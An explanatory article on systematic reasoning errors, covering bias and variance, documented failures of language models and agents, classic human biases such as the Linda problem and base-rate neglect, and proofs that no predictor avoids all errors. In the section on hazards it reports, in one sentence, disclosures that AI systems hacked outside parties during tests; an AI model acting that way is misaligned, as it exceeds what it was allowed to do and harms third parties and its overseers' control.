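# Systematic reasoning errors in human-level AI and what they do in high-stakes tasks

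## What a systematic reasoning error is

A systematic reasoning error is a mistake that a reasoner tends to make in the same direction, so someone who knows the reasoner could predict it. A builder who underestimates how long nearly every job will take makes this kind of error. If the estimates were too long about as often as they were too short, the errors would not be systematic, even if they were just as large. Psychologists have studied predictable errors in human judgement since the 1970s. Computer scientists now look for them in AI systems, some of which give medical advice, run software or carry out research with little supervision.

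A reasoner here is anything that takes in information and returns a conclusion, such as an estimate, a judgement or a choice. A doctor is a reasoner, and so is a chatbot that answers a question about chest pain, whether or not it is conscious. To call a conclusion wrong, one also needs a normative standard, a rule that determines the right answer. The standard is arithmetic for a sum and probability theory for a bet. For a diagnosis, the best available standard is often the agreement of experienced doctors.

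Some standards for what counts as a reasoning error are much firmer than others. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of published mistakes by AI language systems, counts a response as a failure if it departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. Many of its examples can be checked by arithmetic, and nobody will dispute those. Another example asks what Peter should say when his best friend jokes that he is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The correct response, according to the answer key, is to retort that the friend is no professional either. The model chose an apology and a promise to improve, which counted as an error, though plenty of people would apologise too. When the standard is this soft, a "systematic error" may only be a consistent difference between the model's idea of good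 manners and the test writer's.

### Bias and variance

The cleanest definitions come from the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of that science, defines systematic error as the part of the error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and the two add up to the whole. CISMeF's *systematic error* entry, in a French medical catalogue, gives the matching formula from the international union of chemists: take the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements and subtract the true value. Statisticians call the result the bias. They measure random error by the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. A third quantity, the mean squared error, is the average squared distance of the answers from the truth, and a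 short piece of algebra ties the three together:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true value is 100. Estimator A always answers 119, 120 or 121, and estimator B always answers 80, 100 or 120, with each estimator's three answers equally likely.

A's mean is 120, so its bias is +20. Its answers lie 1, 0 and 1 away from that mean, so its variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Its errors against the truth are 19, 20 and 21, so its mean squared error is about 400.67, which equals the squared bias plus the variance (20² + 0.67). B's mean is 100, so its bias is zero. Its variance is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 266.67, and its mean squared error is the same because it has no bias.

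| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 119, 120, 121 | 80, 100, 120 |
| Bias | +20 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.67 | 266.67 |
| Mean squared error, one answer | 400.67 | 266.67 |
| Mean squared error, average of 3 independent answers | 400.22 | 88.89 |
| Mean squared error, average of 100 independent answers | 400.01 | 2.67 |

The last two rows show the effect of averaging *n* independent answers, which divides the variance by *n* but does not change the bias. B's three listed answers happen to average exactly 100. Three new answers usually would not, but B's average approaches the true value as the number of attempts grows. A's average approaches 120, so a thousand more attempts would only make its user more confident in the wrong number.

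Agreement between repeated answers is evidence only of low variance, but someone who did not know the true value would probably trust A, because its answers agree to within two units while B's range over forty. A is easy to correct once somebody has found the offset. Subtracting 20 turns its answers into 99, 100 and 101, which are far better than any single answer from B can be relied on to be. JCGM likewise notes that a known systematic error in an instrument can be corrected for. The hard part is getting enough true values to identify the error.

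JCGM's definition includes errors that vary predictably, which matters for reasoners whose errors depend on how a question is worded. In one test that Song and colleagues cite, two people each spend nine hours on home maintenance. Language models leaned towards "more" when asked whether the second person spends more time than the first, and towards "less" when asked whether that person spends less. Psychologists call a change of answer caused by wording alone a framing effect. The errors roughly cancel if an experimenter pools both wordings, but lean steadily in one direction if the experimenter uses only one. So whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on what the experimenter holds fixed between attempts.

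### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Asking a model the same question many times is easy, which makes it practical to measure the model's bias and variance. This is seldom practical with a person, who remembers the question.

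Two examples in Song and colleagues' survey, both from older models, show the difference between a systematic error and a random one. In the first, Sam finds a transparent bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to the claim that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, although she can see the popcorn. If the model were asked twenty times, about nineteen answers would be wrong, so a majority vote would be wrong too. In the second, John is the father of Paul and Paul is the father of Ben, with two unrelated families mixed in, and the question is whose grandfather John is. The model gave Ben 33% and the two boys from the other families 32% and 31%, which is close to a random guess among the three, with hardly any lean towards a particular wrong name.

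A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. This lets it try an approach, find a contradiction and start again, but it also allows new kinds of error. In one faulty problem in the survey, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, gives three quarters of the remainder to charity and then gives his daughter $700. This is impossible because only $500 is left after rent and charity. An ordinary model answered that Zaid ends up with minus $200. A reasoning model wrote more than 14,000 fragments of text in which it repeatedly questioned its earlier steps and restarted.

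An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. The model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. In a task that long, an early mistake can affect every later step. Song and colleagues describe a programming agent that found a piece of software unavailable, switched to a substitute, and later went back to the missing software as though it had never switched. An agent's wrong command can also run before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence has no effect until someone reads it.

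### What "human-level" means in late 2026

Human-level AI means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work, though not evenly across tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a similar standard, an AI as good as most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on computers. This excludes physical work, dealings with other people and most whole jobs. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets the standard, and he uses "jagged" to describe the remaining unevenness.

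An extreme example comes from November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found the proof working with Claude. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

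These results are compatible because the tasks differ in whether success can be tested. A computer can check every line of a proof. Much professional work is open-ended, with no agreed test, and the weaknesses there are harder to pin down. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version, a fifteen-week website with tests, was accurate but joyless. After he complained, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, it wrote confident readings that took no account of Auden's own comments. The model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none of them unprompted.

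That is one enthusiast's experience with early access to a product, and Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions. Such doubt is an obstacle to measuring bias, because computing a bias requires a true value, and nobody has one for the right tone of a literature course. We can therefore infer little from the label "human-level" about which errors remain, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about a model's judgement in a task where no checker exists.

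### How researchers classify the errors

Song and colleagues sort the failures in their survey along two axes. The first is the kind of reasoning. Embodied reasoning is about the physical world, such as whether a robot one metre wide can pass between a sofa and a table. Informal reasoning covers everyday intuitive judgement, including judgement about what other people think. Formal reasoning applies explicit rules to symbols, as in logic, mathematics and programming.

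The second axis is the kind of failure. A fundamental failure comes from how developers build or train the model, and it appears across many tasks. The best-known example is the reversal curse. GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it replied that it did not have the information. Researchers trace this to one-directional training, in which the model learns to predict each word from the words before it. Training on text that names the son before the mother therefore does little to help the model name the son when given the mother. BERT, an older model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, does not have this problem.

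An application-specific failure occurs in a particular domain where people would expect competence. In a test of reasoning about other minds, Mary picks up a can of Pringles containing mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models correctly answered that Mary does not know about the mould, but when asked what she would do next, they often predicted that she would report it.

A robustness failure is a right answer that turns wrong after a change that should make no difference. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. A model that solved this problem failed once the experimenters added a sentence about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago. (The added sentence makes him fourteen at Claire's birth, which might give a careful reader pause, but it has no bearing on Jessica's age.)

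The most widely applicable way to detect reasoning errors is to test for robustness failures. Experimenters shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question, rename the variables in a program or paraphrase a moral dilemma, and count how often the answer changes. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, so the method reveals errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. However, it misses errors that stay the same every time, such as those of Estimator A, which is always wrong by 20.

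The classification sorts errors by breadth and stability but not by direction, so knowing that a failure is fundamental or application-specific is not enough to determine whether averaging would help. The categories also overlap. For example, Song and colleagues class human-like cognitive biases as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems. Most of their examples come from models from 2023 to 2025, so the examples are better evidence of the forms errors take than of what a current model gets wrong.

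A predictable error does not prove that a model lacks the ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common argument that a model which fails on a slightly altered task never had the skill it seemed to have. It draws on the distinction in linguistics between competence, the capacity itself, and performance, what shows on a given occasion. For example, language models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". The software may cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model processes it, so the mistake may come from how the model receives the word rather than from an inability to count. Similarly, people often judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Psychologists conclude that people use a shortcut in some settings, not that they cannot reason about probability. The argument supports the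 claim that a capacity exists, but it does not show that the capacity is reliable enough for tasks such as giving medical advice, where a wrong answer can harm a patient even if the adviser is competent.

### Whether AI mistakes fall in different places from human ones

People have long experience of how others go wrong and have built safeguards to match. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such safeguards depend on a pattern of error that language models don't follow. Human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, and is likely to admit ignorance of the subject. On their account, language models spread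 mistakes almost evenly over all topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models also state their mistakes with the same confidence as truths.

The essay gives examples but no measurements, and its claim that AI errors are scattered evenly looks too strong. The failures that Song and colleagues collect cluster around reversed facts, letter counts and distracting sentences. A schoolteacher would not expect errors there, because the questions are easy for people. People and models also share some mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah, and Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or smaller language models often did the same. Schneier and Sanders themselves list several similarities, including sensitivity to how a question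 is worded. In November 2026, Mollick wrote that the unevenness of the best models was no longer a matter of simple errors.

The point about confidence has held up better. In the Auden project, the model's tone was the same for weak readings as for sound ones, so a supervisor who waits for signs of hesitation will miss such errors. Schneier and Sanders also propose asking the model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which no human employee would tolerate. The worked example shows that this helps with a reasoner like B, and it also helps when framing effects pull in opposite directions. It does nothing for a reasoner like A, which is why researchers have begun to measure how much of AI failure comes from bias and how much from variance.

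### When an error becomes a hazard

Most errors do little harm. Four conditions turn one into a hazard, and the danger grows with the number that hold at once.

High stakes complicate the idea of a good estimator. Mean squared error treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but in practice they seldom are. Sending a healthy person to hospital wastes an afternoon, while sending home someone who is having a heart attack may kill them. A hospital may well want a triage system that leans towards caution, even though such a system is biased in the statistical sense.

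The next condition is that the action can't be undone. Averaging helped estimator B only because nobody acted until several answers were in. An agent that deletes a file based on its first answer is exposed to the full variance of a single attempt, so random error is as dangerous as systematic error in this case.

Repetition across many copies or users has a different effect. If a thousand copies of A each set a price that should be 100, together they overcharge by about 20,000. A thousand independent copies of B will typically miss the correct total by around 500, in either direction, because the high and low prices mostly cancel. Cancelling helps only when the results are added together. If the numbers are drug doses, an underdose for one patient doesn't correct an overdose for another, and B gives two patients in three the wrong dose. Only A gives everyone the same error in the same direction,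 and a popular AI model is one reasoner used by a very large number of people.

The last condition is the lack of an independent check, meaning one that would not go wrong for the same reason as the thing it checks. A second copy of A is therefore not an independent check on A. The Riemann proof, by contrast, had about as good a check as anyone could ask for. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked it in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, in a wording that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then checked the steps in an inert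 copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

Little else that AI systems do can be checked this way. No proof checker exists for an agent's conduct on a network, for example. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI is falling behind what AI can do. He contrasts mathematical results that have checkable proofs with disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside parties during tests. Taylor runs an AI company and is arguing for public testing tools, but the contrast does not depend on that.

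In most settings, the remaining check is a person who looks before the irreversible step. Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about forthcoming public works, read the agendas of 201 local governments and asked to start sending them requests for records. He stopped it there and settled for a demonstration because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and reads business plans all the time, so he could judge the model's work.

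## Human judgement: the first catalogue of systematic errors

People who check an AI system's work also make systematic errors, and researchers now test language models with many of the questions that first revealed those errors. Much of the catalogue of human errors comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, or shortcuts, which usually work well but "lead to systematic and predictable errors". Psychologists call this line of research the heuristics and biases programme.

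Tversky and Kahneman compared judgement with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which works because distant objects usually look less sharp. In fog everything looks blurred, so people overestimate distances, and in very clear air they underestimate them. Someone who knows about this shortcut and the weather can predict the direction of the error.

### Stereotypes, anchors and frames

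One shortcut is to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly picked at random from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group was told that the set held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group was told the reverse. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times higher in the first group, but the two groups gave almost the same probabilities. One sketch described a 30-year-old called Dick as able, motivated and well liked, which doesn't help distinguish an engineer from a lawyer. Both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, although they correctly answered 70% and 30% when they had no sketch. They showed base-rate neglect, meaning that they ignored how common engineers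 were in the set once they had a description, even an uninformative one.

The best-known anchoring experiment used a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. Kahneman later wrote that the experimenters had built it to stop only at 10 or 65. They spun it in front of the participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, so the number a group saw predicted whether it would guess high or low. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

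People can also supply the anchor themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough.

The wording of a choice can have a similar effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second,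 there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

Neither choice is wrong on its own, but switching between them when only the wording changes is an error, because saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the two descriptions different. But psychologists at the research blog Data Colada reran the problem with "exactly 200" and still found the effect.

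### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of the undergraduates chose the feminist bank teller.

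That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers. In symbols, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Representativeness explains why people err in this direction. Linda resembles a feminist, so adding feminism to the description makes it fit her better, even though it makes the description less likely to be true.

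Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the problem once they saw both statements together. When people did not, they tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations".

| Version of the question | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| The same, with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
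| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 56% |
| Rate from 1 to 9, graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

A reader who sees the two options side by side might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answer would not be an error. The separate ratings tested this explanation by giving participants less reason to read it that way, and the result hardly changed. The "whether or not" wording rules that reading out, and more than half of the participants still made the error.

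Expertise in the subject did not help either. Physicians ranked, by likelihood, the symptoms that a woman with a blood clot in her lung might have. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together, such as breathlessness with partial paralysis, above the untypical one alone. Nearly all of them confirmed that they had not taken the single symptom to mean the only symptom. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group of professionals gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. A planner who judges dangers by how convincing the story sounds will tend to make this mistake, because detail makes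 a story more convincing.

Asking for counts instead of percentages greatly reduced the error, though in a different problem from Linda's. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

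### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if nothing is known about their symptoms. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) report that 45% of respondents said 95%, and only 18% gave the right answer, which is about 2%.

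The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. The bar means "given":

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

The question doesn't give the chance that a sick person tests positive, so we assume it is 100%. A positive result can come from a sick person or a healthy one, which gives P(positive) = (1 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.999) = 0.05095. The probability that someone who tests positive is sick is then 0.001 / 0.05095, or about 0.0196.

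People who answer 95% probably reason that a test with a 5% error rate must be right 95% of the time. But the 5% is the share of healthy people who test positive, and the correct answer is the share of people with positive results who are sick. The question doesn't give the share of sick people the test catches, but this omission doesn't make 95% correct. If the test caught only 80% of them, the chance of disease after a positive result would fall to about 1.6%. The assumption that the person is a random member of the population matters much more. If about half of the people who take the test have the disease, 95% is correct. Doctors who normally order tests only for patients with suspicious symptoms may be used to a rate closer to that, although the question's instructions are to assume no knowledge of symptoms.

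The problem is much easier when stated as a count. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, and a doctor would have them after years of keeping track of patients. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, point out that the arithmetic is shorter in this form because the counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type and accepted an answer only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems when given probabilities and 46% when given frequencies.

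Cosmides and Tooby tried the same approach on the Harvard question with groups of 25 Stanford students. With the original wording, 12% answered correctly. This rose to 56% when the question used frequencies, and to 76% when it also led students through the intermediate counts. Most of the errors in the frequency-only group were the opposite of base-rate neglect, since 28% of its students answered 1 in 1,000, which is the base rate alone.

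Physicians also did better with frequencies. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites a success rate of 10% with probabilities, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report 46% with frequencies. The average effect is smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of many such experiments and found 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with frequencies.

| Participants | Correct with probabilities | Correct with frequencies |
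|---|---|---|
| Stanford students (Cosmides and Tooby) | 12% | 56% to 76% |
| Salzburg students (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage) | 16% | 46% |
| Physicians (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage) | 10% | 46% |
| Many experiments combined (McDowell and Jacobs) | 4% | 24% |

So a better format helps many people, but about three quarters still get the answer wrong. Medical education does not seem to have solved the problem since. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that Manrai and colleagues put the Harvard question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students in 2014, and 14 answered correctly. The most common answer was still 95%, which 27 of them gave, according to a passage from the study quoted in Greenspun's *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (2015).

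In practice, doctors often have to estimate the base rate themselves, and their estimates tend to be too high, an error that better arithmetic would not correct. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes a survey of 414 doctors. Their median estimate of one patient's chance of breast cancer, before any test, was 10%, when the evidence pointed to 0.2%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found overestimates among resident physicians, senior physicians and nurse practitioners.

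### Whether these are errors at all

Gigerenzer (1991) noted that by the end of the 1980s these findings had spread into law, economics, management and medicine. He credited the programme with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic in psychology, although he was already its best-known critic. His disagreement was over what the experiments showed about human rationality.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be irrational. In his view, the standards of reasoning come from people's considered intuitions about particular cases, which philosophers organise into a system, much as linguists work out a grammar from the judgements of native speakers. A theory of people's underlying ability to reason has to rest on the same intuitions, so the standard and the ability can't conflict. If an experimenter marks an answer wrong, either the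 person made a slip in performance or the experimenter applied the wrong standard.

Cohen thought that base rates were often the wrong standard. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, where A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for both diseases indicates B. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 19/23 that the patient has A. Cohen held that the patient should take the treatment for B anyway, because the choice should depend on the evidence about this patient rather than on how common the diseases are.

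Counting the patients makes Cohen's advice hard to accept. Out of 100 such patients, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test wrongly indicates B for 19 of the patients with A and correctly indicates B for 4 of those with B. A hospital that followed the advice would give the wrong treatment to 19 of the 23 patients whose test indicated B.

Cohen also argued that "probable" can mean something other than a relative frequency, such as the weight of the evidence in a court. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some answers based on resemblance could be correct in that sense. But Tversky and Kahneman observe that the conjunction rule also holds in Cohen's own alternative system of probability, so his argument does not justify ranking the conjunction as more probable in the Linda problem.

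Cohen's distinction between ability and performance, which Grzankowski and colleagues apply to language models, holds up better. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the symptom problems with 24 physicians who had made the error, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. They evidently accepted the rule they had broken, which supports Cohen's view that people have the ability.

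Gigerenzer's more practical objection was that the experimenters had posed the problems badly, and that better versions made many of the errors shrink or disappear. One of his examples is overconfidence. People who say they are 90% sure of each answer in a quiz are often right much less than 90% of the time. But when he and his colleagues asked people how many questions they had got right in total, the estimates were quite accurate. The apparent overconfidence also depended on whether the experimenters had picked unusually hard questions.

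Cosmides and Tooby explained this by evolution. Our ancestors could observe that 5 of the last 20 hunts had succeeded, but nobody can observe a 25% chance that today's hunt will succeed. If the mind has machinery for statistics, it should therefore work on counts, and giving it percentages would be like typing binary numbers into an ordinary calculator. Tversky and Kahneman, who had reported the benefit of counts in their heart-attack problem years earlier, had a simpler explanation, which was that counts make it easier to see that one group is part of another. The results in the table fit either explanation.

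Gigerenzer and his followers also stress that simple heuristics can do well in real environments, and some theorists go further, treating certain biases as the best use of limited computation. In one such heuristic, the physicians Green and Mehr replaced a statistical formula for deciding who needed a coronary care unit with three yes-or-no questions about chest pain and the patient's electrocardiogram. According to The Health Care Blog, the questions identified more of the patients who needed the unit and sent fewer of the others there, although they used only a fraction of the information.

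That is good evidence against treating every shortcut as a defect, but the errors in the experiments are still errors. One of Tversky and Kahneman's tests avoided the word "probability", so students could not misunderstand what it meant. They showed students a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 if a chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Anyone who won with the longer sequence would also have won with the shorter one, so choosing the longer one could only lower the chance of winning. But green is the more common colour, which makes the longer sequence look more typical of the die, and 65% of the students playing for real money chose it.

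In a review published in 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked at which people gave which answers. They found that people who did badly on some problems tended to do badly on others, which there would be little reason to expect if errors were random slips. The most able participants also tended to agree with the experimenters about the right answer, and there would be no obvious reason for that if the experimenters had the wrong standard. Among 150 students, the 29 who got the Linda problem right had averaged 82 points more on the SAT, the American university entrance test, than the 121 who got it wrong.

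This is fairly strong evidence about Linda, though a critic could reply that students do well on the SAT partly by seeing what an examiner wants. The evidence is weaker for base rates, because Stanovich and West did not find that more able students favoured the Bayesian answer on problems like the Harvard one. In later work, they also found that ability gave little protection from anchoring or framing when each participant saw only one version of a question. People usually see only one version outside the laboratory too, and knowing a rule doesn't help them unless something prompts them to use it.

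### Which effects survived replication

In the 2010s, psychologists found that many well-known results did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, but the main effects in Tversky and Kahneman's catalogue did. In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated 13 experiments with more than 6,000 participants in 36 groups. Anchoring was even stronger than in the original study. The framing effect in the disease problem also appeared, at about half its original size.

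Two experiments on priming failed to replicate in the same project. Priming is the idea that a passing cue, such as a picture of a flag or of money, can shift people's attitudes without their noticing. A second round in 2018 repeated 28 findings, and only about half of them replicated. One that did was another of Tversky and Kahneman's framing effects, in which people are more willing to make a trip to save a fixed sum on a cheap item than on an expensive one. A subtle kind of anchoring failed to replicate, since calling a phone the P97 instead of the P17 made almost no difference to people's estimates of its sales.

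The pattern suggests that an anchor has a reliable effect when people have to consider the number, as they did with the wheel of fortune, but may have none when the number is merely present. The famous demonstrations of human biases differ greatly in how well they are supported, which matters to anyone listing those biases.

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists expected small samples to closely resemble the population and greatly overestimated the chance that a result would replicate. Kahneman later made the same error himself. In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he told readers that they had no choice but to believe the priming results, and in 2017 he conceded that he had relied too much on studies with small samples.

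### When expert intuition can be trusted

Trained people make these errors, but some professionals still have good instincts. The psychologist Gary Klein studied such people, including commanders of fire crews. One commander was fighting what looked like a kitchen fire when he felt that something was wrong and ordered his men out of the house. The floor where they had been standing collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in the basement, and the commander had noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet without at first knowing why that mattered.

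In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to find where they disagreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had long practice with fast, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable and can be learned. Long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity, so even long experience does not make a forecaster's intuition trustworthy.

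Some doctors get quicker and clearer feedback than others. An anaesthetist sees the effect of a dose within minutes, while a radiologist may never find out whether a faint shadow on a scan was a tumour. The same person can also have good instincts for one task and poor instincts for another, often without knowing which is which.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for reliable intuition hold. Confidence comes largely from how well the evidence fits together. Tversky and Kahneman noted that psychologists who conduct selection interviews often feel sure of their predictions, even when they know the research showing that such interviews predict little.

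People can learn the wrong lesson even from fast feedback. Experienced flight instructors told Tversky and Kahneman that praise made trainees worse and harsh criticism made them better. They had seen many times that a trainee praised for an unusually smooth landing usually did worse on the next one, and a trainee reprimanded for a bad landing usually did better. But landings vary by chance, so an unusually good or bad one tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the instructor says. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

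## Could any reasoner be free of systematic errors?

The errors in Tversky and Kahneman's catalogue might be accidents of human psychology that a better-designed reasoner could avoid. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have studied whether any reasoner could avoid all systematic errors, mostly by looking at programs that forecast a sequence of events one at a time. The answer depends a good deal on who is looking for the errors and how much computing they can do.

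### A sequence that always does the opposite

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computer program could learn every pattern. He was arguing against another philosopher, Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly any set of observations supports any prediction. Putnam pointed out that a machine using the correct formula would be the cleverest possible learning machine. In the reconstruction given in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), such a machine would have to eventually learn any pattern that a computer can generate, and a computer would have to be able to run it. Putnam proved that nothing meets both conditions.

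For any given program, the proof constructs a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) that the program always forecasts wrongly. At each step, we run the program on the sequence so far to get its forecast of the next bit, then add the opposite bit. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The table applies it to two very simple programs. The majority program forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The alternating program forecasts 0 first, then the opposite of the last bit.

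| Position | Majority program's forecast | Sequence built against it | Alternating program's forecast | Sequence built against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both programs are wrong every time, which is worse than guessing, even though a child could continue either sequence. Each program would predict the other's sequence correctly from the second bit onwards. Running both and following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far doesn't solve the problem, because the combination is itself a program, and the same method produces a sequence that it gets wrong every time.

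In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg worked out how complex these sequences need to be. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that generates the defeating sequence need only be slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip each forecast. Every simple predictor therefore gets every forecast wrong on some simple sequence, so a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

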